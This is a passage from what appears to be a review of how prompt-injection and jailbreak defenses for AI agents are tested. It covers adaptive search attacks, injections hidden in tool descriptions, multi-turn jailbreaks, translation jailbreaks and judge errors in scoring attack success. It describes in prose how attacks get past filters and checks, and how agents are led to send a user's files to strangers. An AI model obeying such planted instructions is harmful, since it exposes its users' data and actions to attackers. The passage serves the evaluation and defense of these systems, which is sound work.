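| PromptArmor | 91% | 49% | 82% |
| DataSentinel | 80% | 29% | 44% |
| PromptGuard | 83% | 25% | 74% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 91% | 21% | 81% |

The two attacks pursue different goals, so comparing the columns does not isolate the effect of removing the instruction. Even so, two of the defenses clearly do worse against false information. PIGuard, which screens documents for injected prompts, more than halves the success of inserted instructions but has no effect on false information. With SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections, inserted instructions succeed 5% of the time and false information 58%. Attention Tracker stops both attacks,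 but the system using it answers no questions correctly even without an attack.

These defenses look for instructions in the data or try to keep the model from following them, but a false statement contains no instructions. Geng and colleagues conclude that the attack has turned into disinformation, which neither the model nor the defense can recognize without some other way to check the facts. An attacker can either order the model to give a false answer or just state the falsehood, and the user may end up with the same wrong answer. A developer could reasonably leave out disinformation as a separate problem, but a low ASR on the first attack then gives users little assurance that the answers are correct.

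Labels have an advantage here because they depend on a text's source, not its wording. FIDES would mark the false statement as untrusted, just as it would an instruction, but it would not stop the statement from reaching the user.

### The same attack in a different place

Labels only help if they are correct. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear in the tests, but a real operator has no list of where attacks could appear. In the version Microsoft released, data from a tool counts as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. Microsoft's labels for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, treat everything in a private repository as trusted, which leaves out an attack by a contractor who has access to the repository.

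Someone who supplies a tool can also plant instructions in its description, which an agent's model reads in the tool list before choosing a tool. The planner in the FIDES paper labels the tool list as trusted, so an instruction planted there would not change the conversation's label to untrusted.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured how much it matters where an attack is placed. They gave 13 models AgentDojo tasks and an extra tool that the attacker controlled. In one condition, the attack was in the data the tool returned, as in most benchmarks. In the other, identical text was in the tool's description. The tasks and the rule for success were the same in both conditions.

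Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an attack success rate (ASR) of 9% with the attack in the returned data and 75% with the attack in the description. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the ASR fell from 55% to 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks in returned data, a perfect score on a conventional benchmark, but its average ASR was 29% with the attack in the description.

The 13 models form 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (45%) the model that was safer in one condition was not safer in the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs on average, so a model's rank on the usual test barely predicts its rank on the other.

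The effect on absolute risk varied much more across models. For each model, Sakib and colleagues compared the ASR for returned data with the higher of its two rates. The usual test understated the higher rate by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4 points. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the average falls to 2.1 points. The usual test is therefore adequate for many models and badly wrong for a few, and readers cannot tell which from its result alone. The study covers only two hiding places and essentially one style of attack, so other combinations could give different results.

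Sakib and colleagues also tested three defenses on AgentDojo's Banking suite, using three of the models. The first defense repeats the user's request after the agent has read outside data. The second, called spotlighting, puts markers around that data. The third, a tool filter, withholds tools the task does not seem to need.

| Defense | ASR, returned data | ASR, tool description | Clean utility |
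|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 51% | 65% |
| Repeating the request | 10% | 55% | 73% |
| Spotlighting | 17% | 54% | 69% |
| Tool filter | 0% | 0% | 27% |

Repeating the request cut the attack success rate by almost half for attacks in returned data and raised clean utility, but it did nothing to stop attacks in the tool's description. Testing only attacks in returned data would therefore overstate how useful this defense is. The tool filter stopped both types of attack, probably because the model never saw the attacker's tool, but agents using the filter completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks.

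Whether a test can leave out attacks in tool descriptions depends on who supplies the tools. A bank that writes every tool its agent uses has little reason to expect such attacks, but a company whose customers can connect tools from other suppliers can't assume they are unlikely.

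## Limiting what the attacker knows and how hard they try

A test can place attacks everywhere an outsider could write and still leave out the most dangerous attackers. AgentDojo comes with fixed attack templates, which anyone building a defense can read beforehand. In a test that uses only those templates, the attacker doesn't learn that a defense exists, see attempts fail, or reword them.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

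Kerckhoffs's principle rules out assuming such an attacker. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers and argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is a short secret that users can quickly replace if it leaks. Replacing a whole design takes far longer, and usually too many people know the design for it to stay secret.

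For an AI defense, the principle means that testers should assume attackers know which filter or training method they face. Testers who use a static test assume the opposite, usually without saying so. This exclusion is easy to overlook because a test can include hundreds of injections of every known type and still leave out attackers who adapt to the defense.

Research on image classifiers showed early on that weak attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. Many attacks on a classifier follow its gradient, which measures how small changes to each pixel would affect the output. A defense can stop these attacks by making the gradient useless, but the changes that fool the classifier still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year by a leading conference and found that seven relied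 on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each defense's developers had set for the attacker.

One of the broken defenses resized and padded each image at random. Under the strongest attack its developers tried, it still correctly labeled 33% of the images that it got right without an attack. The developers had dismissed a stronger attack, which accounts for many more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and the figure fell to 0%. Their attacker knew the range of random choices but not the choice made for a given image.

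The other two defenses, which both train the classifier on attacks, performed as well as their developers had reported. An adaptive test can therefore support a defense, though Athalye and colleagues point out that developers who then change the defense must test it again with a new adaptive attack.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. The 14 authors, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. All the attacks repeat one loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the most promising texts and revise them. Four families of attack carry out this loop in different ways:

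- Gradient attacks calculate which tokens to replace.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, rewarding it for texts that come closer to the goal. For each case, the model had 32 sessions of five tries.
- Search attacks use one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to score them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the defended system per case.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent work and revise their text after each try.

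Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense. Two of the defenses, spotlighting and repeating the user's request (also called prompt sandwiching), only change the prompt. Against these two, AgentDojo's static attack had success rates as low as 1%, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Of the filters, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, at 71%.

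The jailbreak defenses did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks reached a 98% success rate against RPO, which adds an optimized instruction to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model against harmful requests. The results for Data Sentinel, a prompt injection detector, show why the attacker's persistence matters. The attacker model's early attempts all scored badly, so a tester who stopped then would have reported that the defense was strong. Partway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them until they worked fully.

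The 1% figure needs care because it comes from using spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, where the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without spotlighting. The table gives results for two ordinary models on 80 AgentDojo cases, except for clean utility, which covers all 97 user tasks.

| Defense | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Clean utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
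|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A developer who tested any of these seven defenses on that model could truthfully report an ASR of 0%, even though the defense had not lowered it.

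On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate by much, and agents using it completed about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but spotlighting cut the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would produce high rates on GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested. The attack success rates for Protect AI are somewhat inflated because they leave out goals that the filter made unreachable by deleting the secret the attacker wanted.

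At least one participant in the contest succeeded in every scenario, including the 29 that the search attack also tried. On those 29, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the best single participant in 75%. The comparison favors the participants as a group, since many people worked on each scenario while the search ran once. It also shows that an average attacker's results are a poor guide to the best attacker's. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of the submissions succeeded on any model, yet participants found 69 successful attacks.

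### What secrecy adds

MELON relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, AgentDojo's static attack got past MELON 23% of the time. The search attack, which used no knowledge of MELON, reached 76% because it happened to find texts that affected only the first run. An attacker who knew exactly how MELON worked reached 95% by deliberately looking for such texts. Most of the increase therefore came from effort, and keeping the design secret would have lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points.

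The attacker's knowledge of the defense made a bigger difference in an earlier study of agents. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses, including two detectors, a filter for unnatural text, reworded input and extra training. They optimized the planted text against each defense, and the attack success rate was then above 50% for every defense. Plain attacks on one of their two agents, built on a Llama model, succeeded only 9% of the time even with no defense.

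For two of the defenses, Zhan and colleagues also tried text they had optimized against the agent alone. This separates the effect of knowing about the defense from the effect of effort.

| Defense | Agent | Optimized without the defense in view | Optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for unnatural text | Llama 8B | 22% | 61% |
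| Rewording outside text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording outside text | Llama 8B | 8% | 54% |

Running a well-known optimization attack therefore doesn't by itself make a test adaptive. A developer who tried only the first kind of text on the Llama agent would have measured 8% for rewording, although an informed attacker could reach 54%.

These attackers had full access to the agent's model, the defense and the prompts. The study also used small models and only 100 cases. It did not test combined defenses, which may be harder to beat.

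### Limits of the twelve-defense study

Nasr and colleagues warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They used different attacks for different defenses and mostly tested each defense on the benchmark its developers had used. The 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 71% for PIGuard come from different attacks, goals and judges, so they do not show that PIGuard is the better defense.

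The study itself excludes defenses that set the agent's plan before the agent reads outside text, such as CaMeL, which runs the plan in a separate program. Nasr and colleagues explain that the attack would certainly fail in most of their scenarios, because planted text cannot change a plan that already exists. They add that these defenses suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility, and they suggest testing them on scenarios where the plan depends on outside data.

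That reason is sensible, and the paper states it openly, though only in an appendix. Five of its authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced CaMeL. The finding that adaptive attacks beat all 12 defenses therefore applies to prompts, training, filters and hidden checks, but does not show how well fixed plans resist them.

### One message or many

Many jailbreak tests also limit the attacker to a single message and score the reply, whereas people normally go back and forth with a chatbot. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers at the data company Scale AI hold full conversations with defended models. The testers pursued 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Up to three people could try each request, and each person had up to 30 minutes per request. The automated attacks in the table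 used one message.

| Defense | Best of six automated attacks | Any of the six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (from the Circuit Breakers paper) | 5% | 8% | 52% |
| LAT | 6% | 10% | 75% |
| DeRTa | 35% | 68% | 88% |

The testers also succeeded 70% of the time against Cygnet, a commercial model whose developers had reported 0% for comparable automated attacks. About 92% of all the successful jailbreaks took more than one message.

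These results don't show how much of the gap came from the extra messages, because the comparison is also between people and programs, and no group of people was limited to a single message. Li and colleagues caution against treating the comparison as one-to-one.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separate some of these factors. In their 21 scenarios, one language model tries to make another break a rule, for instance by revealing a previous user's password or accepting a paper that reviewers had scored too low. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both as attackers and as defenders, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. Scoring the same contests at different cutoffs gave these success rates:

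| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that scored only the first round would have found almost nothing, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

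Part of the increase may come from the choice of scenarios, because Jain and colleagues revised candidates so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The choice of attacker also mattered, since Opus won 17% of its contests in that role and GPT-5.4 only 5%. A model can also refuse to write attacks, which makes the defender look secure.

Each round is a new session, although the paper's subtitle calls the benchmark "multi-turn". The attacker can see earlier rounds and the defender cannot, so the table measures learning across attempts, not the effect of a long conversation. Luck over repeated attempts does not explain the result. In a smaller experiment with three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this history won none of 36 with the same limit of 15 attempts.

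Jain and colleagues also gave the defender a memory, which turned the rounds into one continuing conversation. The attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%, and to 15% when the attacker's instructions were also rewritten to suit a continuing conversation. A defender that can see earlier attempts may recognize the next one more easily. The experiment used one attacker model and 54 contests per condition, so it is only modest evidence that longer conversations don't always help the attacker. Li and colleagues' high rates may be due as much to their testers' skill as to the number of messages.

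The contests also help explain why old attacks make weak tests. Jain and colleagues saved 62 winning sequences of messages and replayed them unchanged. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two models. Testing a new model with attacks collected on other models will therefore tend to make it look safer than it is.

### A defense that held up in a small test

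The strongest contrary evidence concerns defenses that control an agent's actions from outside the model. One of these, Progent, checks every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them as the task proceeds, but an ordinary program enforces them.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules. The attack presented the attacker's action as a harmless, already approved step to try to get the model to add it to the permitted actions. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

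| Suite | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the mean rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise it again. This agrees with the Progent paper, which reported rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for its own adaptive attacks on an agent running GPT-4o. But with Progent, the agent completed only 27% of user tasks under the standard attack, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

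The adaptive result is weaker evidence than it looks. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the standard attack wherever it works better. Choosing the better attack for each suite gives 3.7% in Banking and 10.8% in Slack, and raises the mean from 2.6% to 4.8%. Athalye and colleagues recommended a similar method in 2018, counting the best attack for each image. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense.

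The evaluation used one hand-written template, with no revisions after failures. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack typically needed dozens of tries before its first success, so testing a single template gives little evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve. The agent was also weak, and weaker models tend to be harder to attack, as the original AgentDojo tests showed.

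Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle as Progent, so they have a commercial interest in a good result. But they are open about the study's limits and describe it as one small-scale data point.

Rules enforced by a program are probably still harder to beat than a filter because, as with FIDES, an attacker cannot persuade the program and has to either get the rules changed or reach the goal through permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that use only permitted actions, which they name as the next thing to try. Progent's poor results against altered details on the AgentPI benchmark suggest that such attacks could work.

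### Whether such attackers are realistic

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defense works, not how much computing it takes to break. That is their reply to developers who may object that no real attacker has unlimited time and computing power. They accept that many secure systems depend on a computation being difficult, but breaking cryptography would take more computing than current technology can deliver. A defense that can be broken in a few days on ordinary graphics chips only delays the attacker. Athalye and colleagues had made a similar point about images: if an attack takes ten seconds against one defense and one second against another, the first defense is no more robust.

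The attacks also took less effort than the objection implies. Where the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense. Li and colleagues' human testers needed 13 to 17 minutes on average for a successful jailbreak. Few real attackers would be unable to make that many queries or spend that much time.

The objection is stronger when it concerns access. Against filters, the search attack received the filter's confidence score after each try and saw what the agent did. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually sees neither. If the product is on sale, attackers can get around this by practicing on their own copy, but a company's internal agent is harder to copy. Practicing on a different model would help less, judging by the 12% success rate in Jain and colleagues' replays.

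A developer can have good reasons to test against a less capable attacker. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and a static test can measure that benefit. But the developer should specify the attacker it assumes and explain what stops a real one from doing better. According to Athalye and colleagues, any convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the target model's design and training method and can send it queries.

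## What counts as a successful attack

Two testers can run the same attacks on the same model and report very different rates if they disagree about how far an attack has to get before it counts. Suppose a user finds a wording that stops a chatbot from refusing to write a fake doctor's note. Testers could record a success at any of four points:

- No refusal: the reply contains no refusal, even if it only repeats the request.
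- Some compliance: the chatbot writes a note, but one too vague or garbled to use.
- A useful harmful answer: the note would pass for a real one.
- Real harm: the user hands in the note and an employer accepts it.

Jailbreak tests usually don't measure real harm, because it depends on what people do with the reply. An abusive message may be harmful in itself, but instructions for a crime harm nobody unless they are correct and someone follows them.

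### The origin of StrongREJECT

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. They printed the opening of a reply that seemed to give instructions for making a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and read the replies to the end. Most were empty or incoherent, and the ones about explosives contained nothing usable.

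Many jailbreak papers at the time counted any reply without a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues built a set of 313 forbidden requests and a scoring method that also asks whether the reply would help the attacker. A judge model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 if it is, 0 if not), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

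score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A reply rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal always gets 0, and so does a non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales.

To check the method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak and compared the median rating with the scores of several automated judges. All scores run from 0 to 1.

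| Judge | What it looks for | Average difference from the human score |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | No refusal phrase in the reply | +0.48 |
| Refusal prompt | No refusal, in the opinion of a language model | +0.35 |
| GPT-4 Judge | How harmful the reply is | +0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | Whether the filter flags the reply | −0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | Success, as a specially trained model sees it | +0.01 |
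| StrongREJECT | Willing, specific and convincing replies | +0.01 |

String matching also ranked the jailbreaks in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking correlated with the human ranking at −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Souly and colleagues found that the likely reason is that the jailbreaks that best suppress refusals also tend to make a model less competent. They tested 37 jailbreaks on forbidden requests to Dolphin, which has no safety training and answers such requests anyway, and on harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that had most reduced refusals tended to produce worse answers. Because string matching checks only for refusals, it scores these jailbreaks highest even though their answers are often nonsense.

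The models still look vulnerable under the stricter score. Most of the 37 jailbreaks scored low, but an attacker who picked the best one for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models tested.

StrongREJECT still doesn't measure real harm, because a convincing reply can be wrong. Souly and colleagues also chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the replies would be safe. Even a perfect score on this set therefore doesn't show that the attacker learned anything hard to find.

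### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge affects the reported success rate. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests for each, and scored the replies with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third, Qwen3-30B, follows the StrongREJECT instructions, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. The table combines the three models, so each rate is out of 150.

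| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model revises the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (a story within a story) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (gradient search) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
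| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA (examples of compliance) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

One of the eight attacks translates the request into a low-resource language, meaning one with little text for training models (here Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani). This attack ranks first by keyword matching and last by the StrongREJECT-style judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to it and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal.

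How success is judged also affects reported defense results. A developer who trained these models to refuse requests in the four languages could report that the attack success rate fell from 96% to zero, as measured by keyword matching. Under the stricter judge, the same training would have prevented a successful attack in only 2.7% of cases.

Which judge is more lenient depends on the attack. Switching from the classifier to the StrongREJECT-style judge lowers the success rate of translation from 62.7% to 2.7% but raises that of DeepInception from zero to 37.3%. The classifier may miss harmful content inside a story, or the other judge may score such replies too highly. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the replies, so they could not tell which judge was right. Keyword matching can also be stricter than the StrongREJECT-style judge. On Vicuna, persuasion succeeded for 92%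 of requests by keyword matching and 100% by the StrongREJECT-style judge, presumably because some replies included a refusal phrase and then answered anyway.

Changing the number of tries each attack gets can reverse the ranking of attacks, even when the judge stays the same. On Vicuna, rewriting scored 64% with five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception scored 32% with a single reply. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five replies per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The limit also left rewriting with one starting point instead of five, so having fewer replies may not explain the whole change.

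Another experiment used no attack. When Llama 2 answered each of the 50 plain requests once, all three judges recorded zero successes. Nguyen and colleagues then drew 100 answers to each request at an ordinary randomness setting. Keyword matching found at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the StrongREJECT-style judge for 50%. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

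Part of the increase is probably real, since a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. But 100 answers also give the judge 100 chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one harmless answer out of 100 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A judge that seems reliable on single answers can therefore be unreliable when testers use it to pick the best of many.

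### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

When two judges disagree, neither has to be mistaken, because they may be applying different criteria. A judge's errors can be defined only once the testers have fixed the criterion. Let α be the true success rate under that criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it counts as successes.

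A fraction α of the attacks succeed, and the judge counts TPR × α. The remaining 1 − α fail, and the judge counts FPR × (1 − α) of those by mistake. Adding the two gives

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks succeed against each system 50% of the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each, but one system scores 46% and the other 60%. The error rates in the table follow from these figures, for 100 attacks on each system.

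| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
| Failures that the judge counts | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge has the same overall accuracy on both systems, but it misses more real successes with System A and raises more false alarms with System B. A larger test would not help, because the difference comes from the judge, not chance. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from a jailbreak study, in which both a fixed rule and a GPT-4 judge often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. This error was rare with other models.

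The formula also shows why a reported rate close to zero should be checked against the judge's error rates. If a defense stops every attack, α is 0 and the expected ASR equals the FPR, so a judge with a 3% FPR would report an ASR of about 3%. Missed successes are more dangerous, since a judge that recognizes only one success in five and has no false positives turns a true rate of 10% into a reported 2%. High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out, because if 2% of attacks succeed, a judge that never records a success is still right 98% of the time.

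Testers can correct for these errors if they know both rates. Solving the formula for α gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

which for System A is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%. Both rates have to come from replies by the system under test, with the defense switched on, because a defense can change the kind of reply the judge sees. Chouldechova and colleagues accordingly recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each type of attack.

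### Three stages of an attack on an agent

An agent's actions leave records, so a tester can often check by code whether an attack worked. The tester still has to decide which stage counts. Take the planted message that tells an agent to send the user's bank statements to a stranger:

- Instruction followed: the agent leaves the user's task and starts on the attacker's, for example by opening the folder of statements.
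- Tool called: the model requests the email that would send them.
- Goal achieved: the statements reach the stranger.

Several papers from 2026 report results for more than one stage of an attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* sorts outcomes into four classes: the model refuses, it carries out part of the attack, the software around it blocks the attack, or the attack succeeds. The breach rate is the share of attacks that the model does not refuse, and the penetration rate is the share that fully succeed. *The Envelope Layer* applies these classes to 1,200 tests in which one agent tries to get another to install a malicious tool and hand over a decoy file. The breach rate was 49.2% and the penetration rate was 28.3%. Nearly all the difference came from attacks that the surrounding software blocked.

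Even the penetration rate can leave out real damage. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) writes that "low penetration is not safety". Han tested warning labels on a malicious tool that an attacker had installed in advance. When the agent needed that tool for the user's task, the labels sharply lowered the penetration rate, but 76.1% of the tests still ended in what Han calls local leakage.

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, evaluates each test on three independent criteria: whether the attacker's goal was achieved, whether the user's task suffered, and whether the agent behaved erratically, for instance by repeating the same steps. The last two can detect attacks on availability, which the usual attack success rate (ASR) leaves out.

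*ANGLER* (2026) compares how often web agents engaged with planted content and how often attackers achieved their goal. The rates were 52.4% and 17.1% for fake pop-ups, and 47.0% and 17.8% for distracting content. Newer models rarely engaged with attacks of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so at most 5.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%. But direct prompt injections still achieved the attacker's goal about a third of the time against both.

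The two stages are easy to confuse when one paper cites another. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for web agents with two success rates. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the intermediate rate counts every agent that turns to the attacker's task at any point, and the end-to-end rate counts only agents that complete it. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", which are intermediate rates. *ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a defense for browser agents, calls the end-to-end success of WASP's attacks low.

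An agent may have a low end-to-end attack success rate because following the injection takes too many steps, rather than because the agent resists it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that the user's tasks in WASP take one or two steps, while some of the attacker's goals take many steps across several pages. To separate the two explanations, the paper adds an attacker goal that needs just one click on a link.

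Weaker models may look safer than they are on WASP, as they did on AgentDojo. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also reports that WASP's original attacks no longer work against recent models. After the researchers strengthened the attacks, 17% succeeded against an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.

A developer can avoid the problem by using the criterion that is harder on the defense. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion from the user's task as a successful attack, even if the attacker gains nothing. If the success rate is near zero under that rule, it is also near zero for later stages of the attack, because an agent cannot complete the attacker's task without first turning to it.

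### Faulty checks and a perfect score

A benchmark can apply a sensible criterion badly. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, came across such faults while testing the Sanitizer, a simple filter that uses a language model to rewrite tool output, leaving out anything that looks like a planted instruction, before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo, with a GPT-4o agent, the Sanitizer lowered the attack success rate from 58% to 0% and clean utility from 83% to 74%.

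Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the ease of this result as a sign that the benchmarks were too weak, and examined how they score attacks. The worst fault was in Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the attacker's tool. The benchmark also adds that tool to the agent's selection at every step, whether or not the agent picked it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent select its own tools, the success rate against an undefended agent fell from 74% to 9%, which showed that most of the recorded successes had occurred because the benchmark added the tool.

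In the original version of that benchmark, attacks still succeeded 16% of the time against the Sanitizer. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that some of the attacker's tools do nothing harmful, so the filter lets them through, but the benchmark counts every call as a successful attack. As with the corrected scores for FIDES, this explanation comes from the people who built the defense. Their repair to the benchmark is easier to accept because it lowers the attack success rate for an agent with no defense, which leaves less for the Sanitizer to improve on.

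AgentDojo's faults mainly affected measured utility under attack. In some cases the attacker's text replaced the bill that the user wanted to pay, so no agent could have completed the task. One check required the recipient to have exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and then another failed. Repairing such cases raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 61% to 72%.

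The Sanitizer's 0% was against AgentDojo's standard attack, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a stronger, three-stage attack. It starts with the standard attack and, if that fails, tries seven templates that disguise the injection as harmless background data. If those fail too, a language model given information about the defense revises the text up to ten times. The table gives the cumulative results after each stage on the Slack suite.

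| Defense | Standard attack | Added by disguised text | Added by adaptive attack | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

PromptArmor is a filter whose developers had reported 0.47% on AgentDojo. The total counts a case if any stage succeeds, so it also reflects more tries. The Sanitizer clearly held up better, but 30% is far from the "perfect security" on four benchmarks claimed in the paper's abstract. Even in the ordinary tests, the 16% on Agent Security Bench does not quite support that phrase.

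### A filter and a check that look for the same text

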